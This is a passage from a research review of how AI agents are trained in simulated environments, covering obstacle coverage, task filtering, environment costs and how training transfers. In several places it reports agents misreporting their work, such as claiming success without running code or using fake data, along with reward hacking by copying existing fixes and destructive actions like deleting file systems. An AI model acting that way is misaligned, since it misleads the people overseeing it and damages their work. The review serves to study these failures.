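Agents also get stuck when they need to try an alternative. They may repeat a tool call that has already returned the same result, which *DeLoop* (2026) calls a loop. *TIDE* (2026) reports a loop rate of 32% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in FrozenLake, and finds that larger models from the same family loop less. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. In an early version of their training, Chen and colleagues did not limit how far the model could drift from its starting point, and its repetition rate passed 80% within 30 rounds. They added a limit and gave zero reward to any attempt with four identical calls.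 *DeLoop* instead trains the agent to prefer the action that later got it out of the loop over the one it kept repeating.

The best-documented failures come at the end of a task, when agents report success without having verified it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the misleading claims found overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong branch of a project and reported that it was done. Stronger models do this too. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol vouching for the final version of a program without ever having run that version.

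In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Between 59% and 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, depending on the model. Outcome rewards may do little to prevent this, since a grader that checks only the finished files doesn't penalise a false report about them.

### Obstacles that would tell a routine from adaptation

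An agent that follows a fixed routine and one that adapts may respond to an ordinary failure in the same way. They differ when the usual next step is a mistake, because the adaptive agent should notice this and do something else.

Misleading messages are one such case. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models on tasks in which a login had expired. The agents had a login tool and had used it earlier in the conversation. When the error message gave only the cause, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of runs. When the message also advised running a command in a terminal, which the agents didn't have, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell to 6%. The older GPT-5.5 fell only from 76% to 58%.

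In most of its failed runs, GPT-6 Astra left the repair to the user, for example by asking for a new sign-in. It may have done so out of caution rather than inability, since OpenAI's guidance describes the model as more inclined than its predecessor to come back for review. Wrong advice that the agents could act on did almost no harm. They recovered in 81% of runs on average when the message included advice to call the wrong tool, compared with 82% with no advice. Trying the bad suggestion apparently gave them enough evidence to reject it.

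According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a tool that keeps returning misleading results can leave an agent worse off than having no tool, though performance partly recovers once reliable evidence returns. Users can also mislead agents. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that users who report a software bug often guess at its cause, and that agents frequently follow a wrong guess.

A harder case is a fault that the usual fix makes worse. Retrying a login is sensible after a network fault, but some accounts lock after five failed logins. Retrying a request to an overloaded server adds to the load. A good test would present a familiar error whose usual fix does harm and check whether the agent changes course as the situation gets worse. The lessons that failed in Ji and colleagues' experiment are similar, but those failures came from applying a fix where there was no fault.

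Training may even discourage agents from stopping when they should. When every route was closed in Chen and colleagues' tasks, the right response was to stop, but the benchmark's grader gave no credit for stopping. The researchers chose not to add a reward for it because that might have taught the agent to give up too early.

The third case is when failed attempts do harm. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) finds that retries help agents that first pick the wrong tool, but can't undo a leaked password. A trial-and-error routine is poorly suited to deleting files or sending payments, where the agent should investigate before it acts. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern, since their trained agents became better at recovering but no better at choosing each action.

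### Whether a general routine simply is adaptation

The distinction between having a fixed routine and being able to learn may not hold, because a fixed routine can contain the ability to learn. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if RL² training fully succeeds, the network becomes a learning algorithm in its own right and needs no further changes to its weights. Jiang and colleagues similarly describe an agent's strategy of exploring first and then using what it found as "itself an RL algorithm". People who adapt well also rely on habits, such as changing one thing at a time.

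This view seems right but incomplete. An agent that tracks down an unfamiliar fault has adapted, even if it used familiar steps. But a learned strategy suits the tasks it was learned on, so an agent trained where error messages were accurate and retries carried no penalty may have learned a routine that depends on both.

The routine also doesn't specify how to do its hardest steps. When a colleague keeps deleting the program's files, isolating the cause is one step of the routine, but the agent still has to think of the possibility that a person is responsible. The rest is easy, because the agent can then look up who was logged in when the files disappeared.

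Whether that thought belongs to a very general routine or counts as adaptation is mostly a question of definition. Researchers could measure whether agents have it by training an agent only on failures with technical causes, then testing it on failures that look the same but that somebody caused on purpose.

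## Which obstacles today's training environments contain and which they leave out

In the training environments that outsiders can inspect, most obstacles have technical causes. A test fails, a record is missing or a form rejects a date, but nobody deliberately deletes the agent's files. The leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish little about their environments, which may contain more obstacles. The evidence comes from interviews with people in the industry, collections of environments released by universities and startups, and technical reports by Chinese developers.

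### What AI companies buy

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from leading and smaller AI laboratories and from startups that build environments. Mathematics and coding tasks are still the most common, but much of the growth is now in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Sellers of environments copy the software people use for this work, so an agent might practise on an imitation of Airbnb, Excel or the Bloomberg terminal that financial analysts use.

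Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks reach $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000. One interviewee said a good copy of a product as complex as Slack costs about $300,000, though a single copy can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

Buyers worry most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the solution online. Preventing this requires repairing each grader many times. Buyers also want tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy. One interviewee suggested a maximum pass rate of about 70%, in addition to the minimum of 2–3%, and a company might discard a task above that maximum. Quality is uneven. A researcher at one laboratory complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that sellers have an AI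 model code the site and barely check it.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. Each $100 environment would get about an hour of an engineer's time. Greenblatt estimated that the computing for training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, and thought it reasonable to spend a similar amount on making the task.

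At the prices Barber and Denain report, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. An obstacle built into one task in 10,000 would appear in 50 to 500 of them, and an obstacle built into one task in a million would appear in five at most. A budget of this size could therefore cover fairly rare obstacles, if the builders think of them and can reproduce them.

Greenblatt expected steady gains rather than a jump, mainly because AI companies were already getting better environments in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend of those years includes the benefit. Moving more effort into environments also takes it away from other work that was probably almost as useful. A jump would require companies to have neglected an unusually good investment, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence of that. One of his supporting guesses was that models might need about three years before they could build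 good environments mostly on their own, but DeepSeek had automated most of that work within about a year.

### Spending by late 2026

Nobody publishes a total for reinforcement learning environments alone. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in the year from September 2025. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by a venture-capital firm, estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026.

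Figures for the wider training-data market are larger. Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks and judge answers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Mercor did not buy a startup that designs environments until July, so most of that money probably paid for other services. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but it also gives no separate figure for environments.

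Buyers have also become more careful. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that in China, a recording of someone doing a job from start to finish can sell for about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500). AI companies now test whether such purchases improve a model, and they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be messy.

Handmade tasks are expensive compared with some training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model at $2.6 million. Each training step used 1,568 tasks. Even at $200 per handmade task, the same amount would pay for only enough new tasks for about eight steps. Xiaomi, like DeepSeek, has AI agents build most of its tasks.

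### How agents build environments

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for computer use. The system produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop programs and 94 are imitation web applications.

To build a web application, one agent studies the real product and writes a specification, a second writes the code, and a third clicks on everything and reports what doesn't match. To build a task, one agent prepares two copies of the software, one as it should be when the task begins and one as it should be when the task ends. Another agent writes the grader without seeing how the first prepared the copies. The two agents keep revising until the grader distinguishes the unfinished copy from the finished one. Other models then vote on whether the task is clear and feasible, and a strong model attempts it to confirm that it is solvable.

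The builders can also change an environment's contents without changing its code. The same simulated email program might start with an empty inbox, a backlog of hundreds of messages or a discussion among several people about a project deadline. This creates new instances of known obstacles with little effort.

Training on about 11,000 of the tasks raised a large Qwen model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test, from 62.2% to 72.6%.

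*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses real programs instead of imitations. The team estimated how much economic activity depends on each of about 16,600 programs, then chose 200 and made more than 10,000 tasks for them, in fields from medical imaging to accounting. Only about 3,400 of the programs, or a fifth, were suitable. The rest needed an online account, a paid licence or special hardware, or had no graphical interface. Where possible, the team substituted a similar program that ran freely, so an agent trained this way may learn accounting software well without ever encountering an expired licence.

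The agents that build these environments also run into obstacles. Aggarwal and colleagues found that they stopped early, used fake data or left a program on its setup screen while claiming to have finished, so a second agent had to inspect the evidence. The agent in training starts later, on a machine where the software already works, so an obstacle like the halted installation may come up during construction and be gone before training begins. DeepSeek's model gets some of this experience because DeepSeek also trains it to construct tasks.

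Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) generates tasks without imitating any particular product. One agent invents a small business with a database and a set of tools, such as a day spa where the tools list treatments and book appointments. It then makes the task harder in stages, using methods such as adding rules, irrelevant tools and spelling mistakes. A second agent attempts each version to check that the pass rate falls within a set range.

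In one of the hardest spa tasks, a pregnant customer asks for a massage with soft pressure. The database lists a "Prenatal Massage" that sounds ideal but has medium pressure. The model GLM-5.1 usually books it, and solved the task in 22% of attempts. The agent has to check the massage's pressure instead of relying on its name, which is good practice for troubleshooting. But the customer says there is no need to ask before booking, so the agent gets no practice at asking.

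Two other collections are of similar size. *AgentMercury* (2026) generates fictional companies for an agent to investigate, and *MintAct* (2026) generates desktop and mobile applications.

| Collection | Tasks | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentMercury* | 43,300 | 4,326 fictional companies |
| Wang and colleagues | 32,112 | 110 applications |
| *MintAct* | about 16,300 | 3,348 variants of applications |
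| Aggarwal and colleagues | over 10,000 | 200 programs |
| Prime Intellect | 4,504 | 1,040 fictional domains |

These totals are small next to the 11 million day-long tasks in Mechanize's estimate of 10,000 years of practice. They are also a poor guide to how many types of obstacle the tasks contain. *BehaviorPilot* (2026) points out that different tasks can call for the same pattern of tool use while other behaviours get little training. For example, a task set in a day spa and one set in a dental clinic may both consist of finding an available person and making a booking.

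### Depth against number

Microsoft's *Echoverse* argues for building a few detailed environments. The team built twelve, which it calls worlds. Ten imitate whole products, including email, calendars, banking, health records and code hosting. Each of the other two presents many designs of one control that agents kept getting wrong, either the date picker or the nested search filter.

The team uses "depth" to mean that actions have the same consequences as in the real product. Cancelling a meeting removes it from both people's calendars. An early choice in a booking limits later options. Permissions and error messages follow the real product's rules, and the grader checks the application's database rather than the screen.

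Training a model with 9 billion parameters only to imitate GPT-5.4's successful attempts in all twelve worlds raised its average score across fourteen sets of test tasks from 36.5% to 67.1%. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 80.7%. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on five of the worlds then raised the small model's score on new tasks in those worlds from 58.8% to 68.0%.

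To test depth separately, the team built a shallow and a deep world for each of two real websites. The shallow worlds had short, self-contained tasks, while in the deep ones each step changed what was possible later. The team then tested the models on the real sites.

| Real website | Before training | After shallow world | After deep world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
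| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

The team concludes that shallow worlds can do harm, because they let an agent repeat actions that have no effect without consequence. The evidence for harm is weak, since the five-point fall on Allrecipes is only about two tasks if that test was about as large as the Hugging Face test, which had 37. The advantage of deep worlds over shallow ones is larger and appears on both sites.

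Going from two worlds to twelve kept improving the results, but increasing the demonstrations from 6,400 to 20,000 within the same worlds barely changed the score on one test of real websites (54.8% to 55.6%) and lowered it on another (40.1% to 37.2%). The experiments therefore favour depth and variety over more demonstrations in the same worlds.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that spreading 3,000 demonstrations over 80 applications instead of 10 helped only modestly, while doubling the number of demonstrations helped more. The two results may be compatible, since 6,000 demonstrations is below the point at which Microsoft's gains on real websites had levelled off. Wang and colleagues also tested on desktop tasks rather than real websites.

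### The supply compared with the obstacles

Missing information is one of the better-covered obstacles, as long as the agent can look it up. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a calendar environment in which an agent can see only part of other people's schedules and change only some of them. Agents succeeded in about 90% of tasks when the instructions gave the exact identifier of each calendar, but in only about 40% when the instructions described the calendars in ordinary language, as real users would.

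Training environments cover bot detection much less well, and Microsoft's results give a rough idea of how much it matters. On one test of real websites, the trained model scored 71.5% when the set-up kept sites from blocking it and 55.6% when it didn't. The untrained model scored 66.5% and 50.9%. Both models lost about 16 points when sites could block them, so training on the twelve worlds did not reduce the loss. On a second test, the loss was 11 points before training and 6 after.

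The table classifies ten kinds of obstacle based on published descriptions of training environments. "Common" means the obstacle routinely occurs in many tasks. "Simulated" means some environments include an imitation of it. The leading American companies have not disclosed what their own environments contain for any of the ten.

| Obstacle | Supply | What the environments contain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
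| Software errors | Common | Bugs and failing tests; few network or server faults | *MiMo-V2.6*; Wang and colleagues |
| Missing information | Common | Facts the agent can find with its tools | Prime Intellect; Agentic AI Foundation |
| Ambiguous instructions | Simulated | Vague descriptions with one correct reading | Prime Intellect |
| Permissions | Simulated | Roles and limited access within one application | Microsoft; Agentic AI Foundation |
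| Interface changes | Simulated | Many designs of one control, but no redesign partway through training | Microsoft |
| Bot detection | Largely absent | Copies of websites that accept automated visitors | Wang and colleagues |
| Identity and payment checks | Payments simulated, identity checks largely absent | Bookings and transfers; no realistic login procedures | Microsoft; Wang and colleagues |
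| Uncooperative people | Largely absent | Simulated users who want the task done | *AgentMercury*; otherwise not disclosed |
| Irreversible actions | Simulated | Damage that lowers the score until the next reset | *MiMo-V2.6*; *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Active defenders | Largely absent | Security tasks against programs that don't respond | *MiMo-V2.6*; otherwise not disclosed |

The obstacles near the top mostly come from software, and those near the bottom mostly from other people and organisations. This is roughly what one would expect if builders can only supply obstacles they can reset. Some gaps could still close. Barber and Denain report growing interest in tasks that involve a conversation with a user, and a language model could play a user who refuses to help. But Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, conclude from a survey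 of the field that existing environments are poorly suited to situations with several agents.

Security is the clearest case of partial coverage. Xiaomi's security tasks draw on tens of thousands of confirmed software bugs, and the agent has to show that it can trigger a particular one. This gives the agent plenty of practice at analysing programs. But the program stays the same even after a hundred attempts, whereas a security team would have noticed them by then.

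Irreversible actions are harder to classify. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents in training have deleted essential system files and whole file systems. DeepSeek counts a crash that the agent caused as a failed attempt and also sends the training system a separate signal, whose effect the paper doesn't describe. This gives the agent some reason to avoid such damage, but if training penalizes a crash no more than any other failure, the agent has little more reason to avoid deleting a file system than to avoid failing a single test.

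### What the filters remove

Some of the gaps are deliberate. An agent learns nothing from a task that no attempt can solve, and it can learn the wrong thing from one with an unreliable grader. Such tasks are a common and serious problem. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. Builders therefore screen their tasks, which also removes obstacles that an agent will meet in real work.

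Requiring every task to be solvable removes dead ends from training. Wang and colleagues' system keeps a task only if a strong model can complete it, so the agent never trains on an obstacle that always defeats the strong model. Agents also get little practice at recognising impossible tasks. If every training task has a solution, persistence is always the right policy. But when a user asks for a file that someone permanently deleted last year, the agent should stop and tell the user that the file can't be recovered.

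Screening for clarity also removes ambiguity. Wang and colleagues' filter rejects tasks with unclear instructions, because a grader can't fairly score an answer when two readings are reasonable. At Prime Intellect, resolving ambiguity is the rarest of the nine sources of difficulty, and the company says it takes more careful design than the others. The ambiguous tasks that remain have one correct reading that the agent can discover by itself, whereas a real request may have no correct reading until the user decides on one.

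Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, are a third case. *MiMo-V2.6* requires the tests for a coding task to give the same results in eight reruns. If a fault affects each run independently with probability $f$, the task passes the screen with probability

$$(1-f)^8$$

A test that fails spuriously in half of its runs has a 0.4% chance of getting through the screen. The chance is 43% for a test that fails spuriously in 10% of runs and 92% for one that does so in 1%. The screen therefore removes nearly all of the flakiest tests but leaves many that are only occasionally flaky. An agent working in a real repository needs to know that a test can fail even when the code is correct, and that rerunning it is sometimes the best first step. Training on screened tasks gives the agent less reason to learn this.

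Training environments leave out network faults for the same reason. Xiaomi runs its office environments entirely on local copies of software, which avoids variable connections and limits on outside services. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* notes that when a page hangs or the environment crashes, developers must decide whether to count the episode as failed or invalid. Discarding invalid episodes avoids penalizing the agent for faults it didn't cause. But if a developer discards every episode in which a page hangs, the agent never learns what to do when that happens.

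Measures against cheating also narrow the range of obstacles. Xiaomi found agents downloading a newer version of the program they were supposed to repair and copying the fix, so it cut the coding environments off from the internet and stored offline copies of the packages needed to rebuild each project. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts in the final runs. But agents in these environments can't look online for an existing fix, which an engineer may do first. They are also unlikely to face a missing library like the one in the halted installation, because the builders have already supplied the libraries.

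In the coverage formula, a filter that always rejects an obstacle sets that obstacle's share of training episodes, $q_i$, to zero. The builders then have to put the obstacle back deliberately, with a grader that rewards the right response. For an impossible task, that could be an accurate report that the task is impossible. For a network fault, the builders could schedule failures in the environment, much as Chen and colleagues made tools fail in their customer-service tasks.

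### Habits from flawed copies

A copy of a website can also contain an obstacle but teach the agent the wrong response to it. Amazon AGI Lab warns that if an environment is too simple, for example because some buttons do nothing, the agent learns a "happy path" through it and fails as soon as a real site behaves differently.

Microsoft found several such defects in its own worlds. In the travel-booking world, a faulty control for the number of guests meant that some correct bookings never registered. After the repair, an agent could complete 78% of those bookings, up from 48%. In the forum world, agents solved none of 37 tasks before the team fixed the interface and made pages load faster, and 36 afterward. A broken task gives GRPO no learning signal if every attempt fails, but if a few attempts succeed through some accident of the broken control, training reinforces the actions that happened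 to work.

The repairs seem to have been worth the effort. The small model's score in the travel world rose from 16.2% to 38.5% over two rounds of improving that world and retraining. But the repaired world also supplied new training examples, so the gain doesn't show how much harm the defects alone had done.

Graders that check only the final state can also reward destructive behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that produces the same result. An agent asked to correct one figure could delete the spreadsheet, rebuild it, and still get full marks. In a real office, a colleague might have been working in that spreadsheet at the time. Xiaomi's graders check for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases, which catches lasting damage but not damage the agent undoes before the task ends.

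Still, an agent trained in a copy that always responds promptly doesn't necessarily learn to act without checking results. Wang and colleagues limited the number of steps, so their agent learned to send several actions at once, which shortened its attempts by 33–45%. But it combined only predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an item, and took separate steps when it needed to see the result first.

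## Whether training gains carry over to unfamiliar environments

When researchers train a small model in one environment and test it in others, its performance usually improves only slightly and sometimes gets worse. Experiments with many more environments, or with a much larger model, get better results, though their tests are often more similar to the training.

### One environment at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small open models, the 3-billion and 7-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, in one of five text environments and then tested each model in all five. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; AlfWorld, where it does household tasks; and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid and handles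 objects. They trained the models with GRPO, using eight attempts per task.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, in per cent. The last column gives the average change in the four environments the model had not trained in.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
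| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Across both models, training raised the score in the training environment by 15 to 79 points, but the average gain in other environments was only 3.4 points for the larger model and 3.3 for the smaller one. These averages slightly overstate how well the gains carry over, because about three fifths of the larger model's net gain in other environments came from BabyAI, where it already did well. On SearchQA, training in another environment never added more than about two points.

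The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the score rose by 18 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked the relevant facts out of long results, skills that both environments require.

The worst result came from training on BabyAI and testing on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the agent's reliance on a list of available actions, which BabyAI provides at each step and WebShop doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model improved on WebShop after the same training, from 15.3% to 28.4%. It got worse at AlfWorld, falling from 13.2% to 4.5%.

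These results weaken the case that training teaches a general troubleshooting routine. In one case, an agent trained in AlfWorld kept repeating nearly the same search on SearchQA, while an agent trained on SearchQA made its query more specific after a failure. The SearchQA-trained agent had learned to try an alternative, but perhaps only for searches. AlfWorld may be a poor place to learn troubleshooting because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which doesn't tell the agent what went wrong.

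Transfer was much better when only the difficulty changed. The larger model's score on WebShop's harder tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5% after training on only the easier ones.

### Several environments in turn

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one of five environments and then in another, covering all 20 possible orders. Its score in the first environment fell by about 2 points on average during the second round of training, and by 9 points at most. When the team trained it in all five environments one after another, it performed about as well as a model trained on a mixture of all five. A developer can therefore add environments over time without losing much of the earlier training.

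The 20 pairs test whether variety improves transfer, because each left three environments unseen, whereas the mixture left none. Averaged over all the pairs, the model scored 3.8 points above the untrained model in the unseen environments, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. The second environment therefore added only 0.4 points on average.

The order of the training environments sometimes mattered a great deal. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6% on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0%, lower than with no training. The team suggests that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to one with little works as a progression from easy to hard.

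### Which environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues found worse transfer with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used WebShop, AlfWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so the team had it imitate expert demonstrations there, mixed with its own attempts at WebShop and AlfWorld. They compare this step to mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning in one environment.

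| Trained in | AlfWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| AlfWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. Training in SciWorld did the least harm, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and AlfWorld. The amount of harm seemed to depend on how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the tasks require. Realism mattered less. Sokoban has nothing to do with laboratories, but training on it left the SciWorld score at 13.0%, compared with 10.0% after training in AlfWorld, whose household tasks resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks.

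This pattern is weak evidence because it comes from only four environments. The team measured planning by the average number of steps the agent took, counting a failure as 50 steps. AlfWorld's score of 42.0 was close to SciWorld's 43.5 and Sokoban's 44.0. The Sokoban model had also learned less in its own environment than the AlfWorld model had in AlfWorld. After twice as much training, the Sokoban model's gain in its own environment passed the AlfWorld model's, but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, no better than the AlfWorld model's. It kept its advantage on WebShop.

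A second experiment gives better evidence about the effect of information, because the team changed nothing else. In about half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor displaying a shopping page, but kept the tasks and rewards the same. This resembles domain randomisation and presumably forces the agent to pick out the relevant details.

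The added details raised scores in unseen environments in 11 of 15 comparisons and lowered them in 3. For example, the model trained on WebShop had a household score of 25.8% with the added details and 17.0% without them. This was the only comparison in which the model with the added details scored higher than it had before reinforcement learning. In the other 14 it scored lower, so the technique mostly reduced the harm from narrow training.

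Mid-training helped preserve the skills it covered but worsened the loss of others. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with mid-training and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. Mid-training had not included Sokoban, and after reinforcement learning on WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with mid-training but stayed at about 12.5% without it.

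Reasoning step by step before each action often made an even larger difference. When the team turned it off during training and testing, the model trained in AlfWorld still did well there but scored 1.0% on WebShop instead of 30.5%. Without reasoning, a model can apparently learn shortcuts that work only in one environment. However, models trained on WebShop did better at Sokoban without reasoning.

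### Unseen websites

In *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar websites from 26.2% to 42.9%. The model trained on about 292,000 tasks from 128,000 real websites, using screenshots, clicks and typing. The test had 1,167 further tasks, each on a different website excluded from training. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 of these test tasks.

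GPT-4o graded the attempts in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning what GPT-4o accepts. The team compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on only 80 attempts.

They also varied the training to see what produced the gain. Each row of the table changes one thing from the row above.

| Training set-up | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the topics, weighted towards harder tasks | 31.0% |
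| All topics, with the same weighting | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| All difficulties, in their natural proportions | 38.2% |
| The same, with a step budget one third smaller | 42.9% |

Removing half of the topics from the training tasks reduced the score, even though about 150,000 tasks remained and the agent made only about 36,000 attempts. Variety therefore seems to matter independently of quantity, although the test probably included some of the removed topics. Training on easy tasks worked surprisingly well, perhaps because they covered many more websites than the hard tasks.

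The largest gain came from shortening the episodes. Bai and colleagues cut the limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 steps to 10, 20 and 30. They suggest that tighter limits exclude successes the agent reaches only after long wandering, so training reinforces quicker solutions. The tighter limits also exclude episodes in which the agent makes a mistake and recovers late. But scores on the hard tasks also rose, so any lost practice at late recovery did not outweigh the benefit in this test.

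The experiment also weakens Patel's claim that training needs a replayable environment. Live websites change between attempts, and the agent still learned from them. But looking up a product code doesn't change a website the way making a purchase does. The training system also kept a list of websites that blocked the agent and avoided them, so the agent got little practice with bot detection. In *WEBLICA*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), a team at Apple, instead recorded real websites' responses so that an agent could replay them, and trained a model of the same size in thousands of environments. The model did better than similarly sized open models on several web benchmarks.

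### One detailed company

The most favourable result from a single environment comes from a much larger model. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, to do customer support for a fictional seller of computer parts. The environment has 23 tools and over 2,500 linked records, such as customers, orders and products. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model's pass rate on 150 new tasks in the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

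It also improved on outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon: long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon provides the most interesting evidence, because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The model also became more reliable, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10. It took more steps per task, which the team interprets as more thorough exploration and checking.

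All the researchers work for Surge AI, which makes and sells such environments. They credit the environment's realism, variety and expert-written grading for the gains, but they trained only one model and did not compare the environment with a simpler one, which might have worked just as well.

Training GLM 4.6 in one environment improved its performance in others. This is a counterexample to a strong reading of *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), which argues that adding tasks within one environment does not generally improve adaptation to others, because such training rewards the agent only for doing well in that one environment. A large model may already have most of the skills that customer support, server management and grading share, so that practising them in one environment makes it use them more consistently in all of them.

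### New subjects on the same computer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, trained and tested an agent in the same environment but on different subjects. The environment is a simple virtual computer where the agent can run commands and edit files. In training, the agent answered questions about documents stored on the computer as files, often alongside irrelevant files. The table shows results with access to the computer for two Qwen models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion that specialises in coding.

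| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 53.3 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 36.1 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Software repair | 11.2 | 12.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 |

The small model gained a lot, but much of what it learned was how to use the computer at all. Before training, it scored 46.0 in mathematics without the computer and 32.5 with it, because it took many steps that achieved little. Training cut its average number of steps from 24 to 7. The larger model could already use the computer well, and it gained little except on long documents, which were close to what it was trained on.

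The team also trained the small model on other tasks. Training on mathematics raised its average score on the first six tests in the table by 8 points, compared with 10 for the stored documents and only 0.2 for software repair. Placing the same documents in the model's instructions, so that it didn't have to look for them, raised the score by about 5 points. Having to find information seems to have helped the model in other subjects.

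The poor result for software repair is some evidence against the coverage view, since coding makes up a large share of agentic training. But it may not apply to stronger models, because the small model repaired only about one program in nine before training and so had few successes to learn from.

### How unfamiliar the tests were

"Unseen" means something different in each of these experiments. The table shows what each one kept out of training and what stayed the same. The last column classifies the obstacles by the three degrees of novelty: the same obstacle, a new instance of a known type, and a new type.

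| Experiment | Kept out of training | Shared with training | Likely novelty of the obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Whole environments, with their own rules and commands | Text commands and replies | New instances and some new types |
| Bai and colleagues | Websites | Browser, screenshots and clicks | Mostly new instances |
| Mehta and colleagues, same company | Tasks | Company, records and tools | Repeats and new instances |
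| Mehta and colleagues, outside benchmarks | Shops and applications | Calling tools to do office work | Mostly new instances, perhaps some new types |
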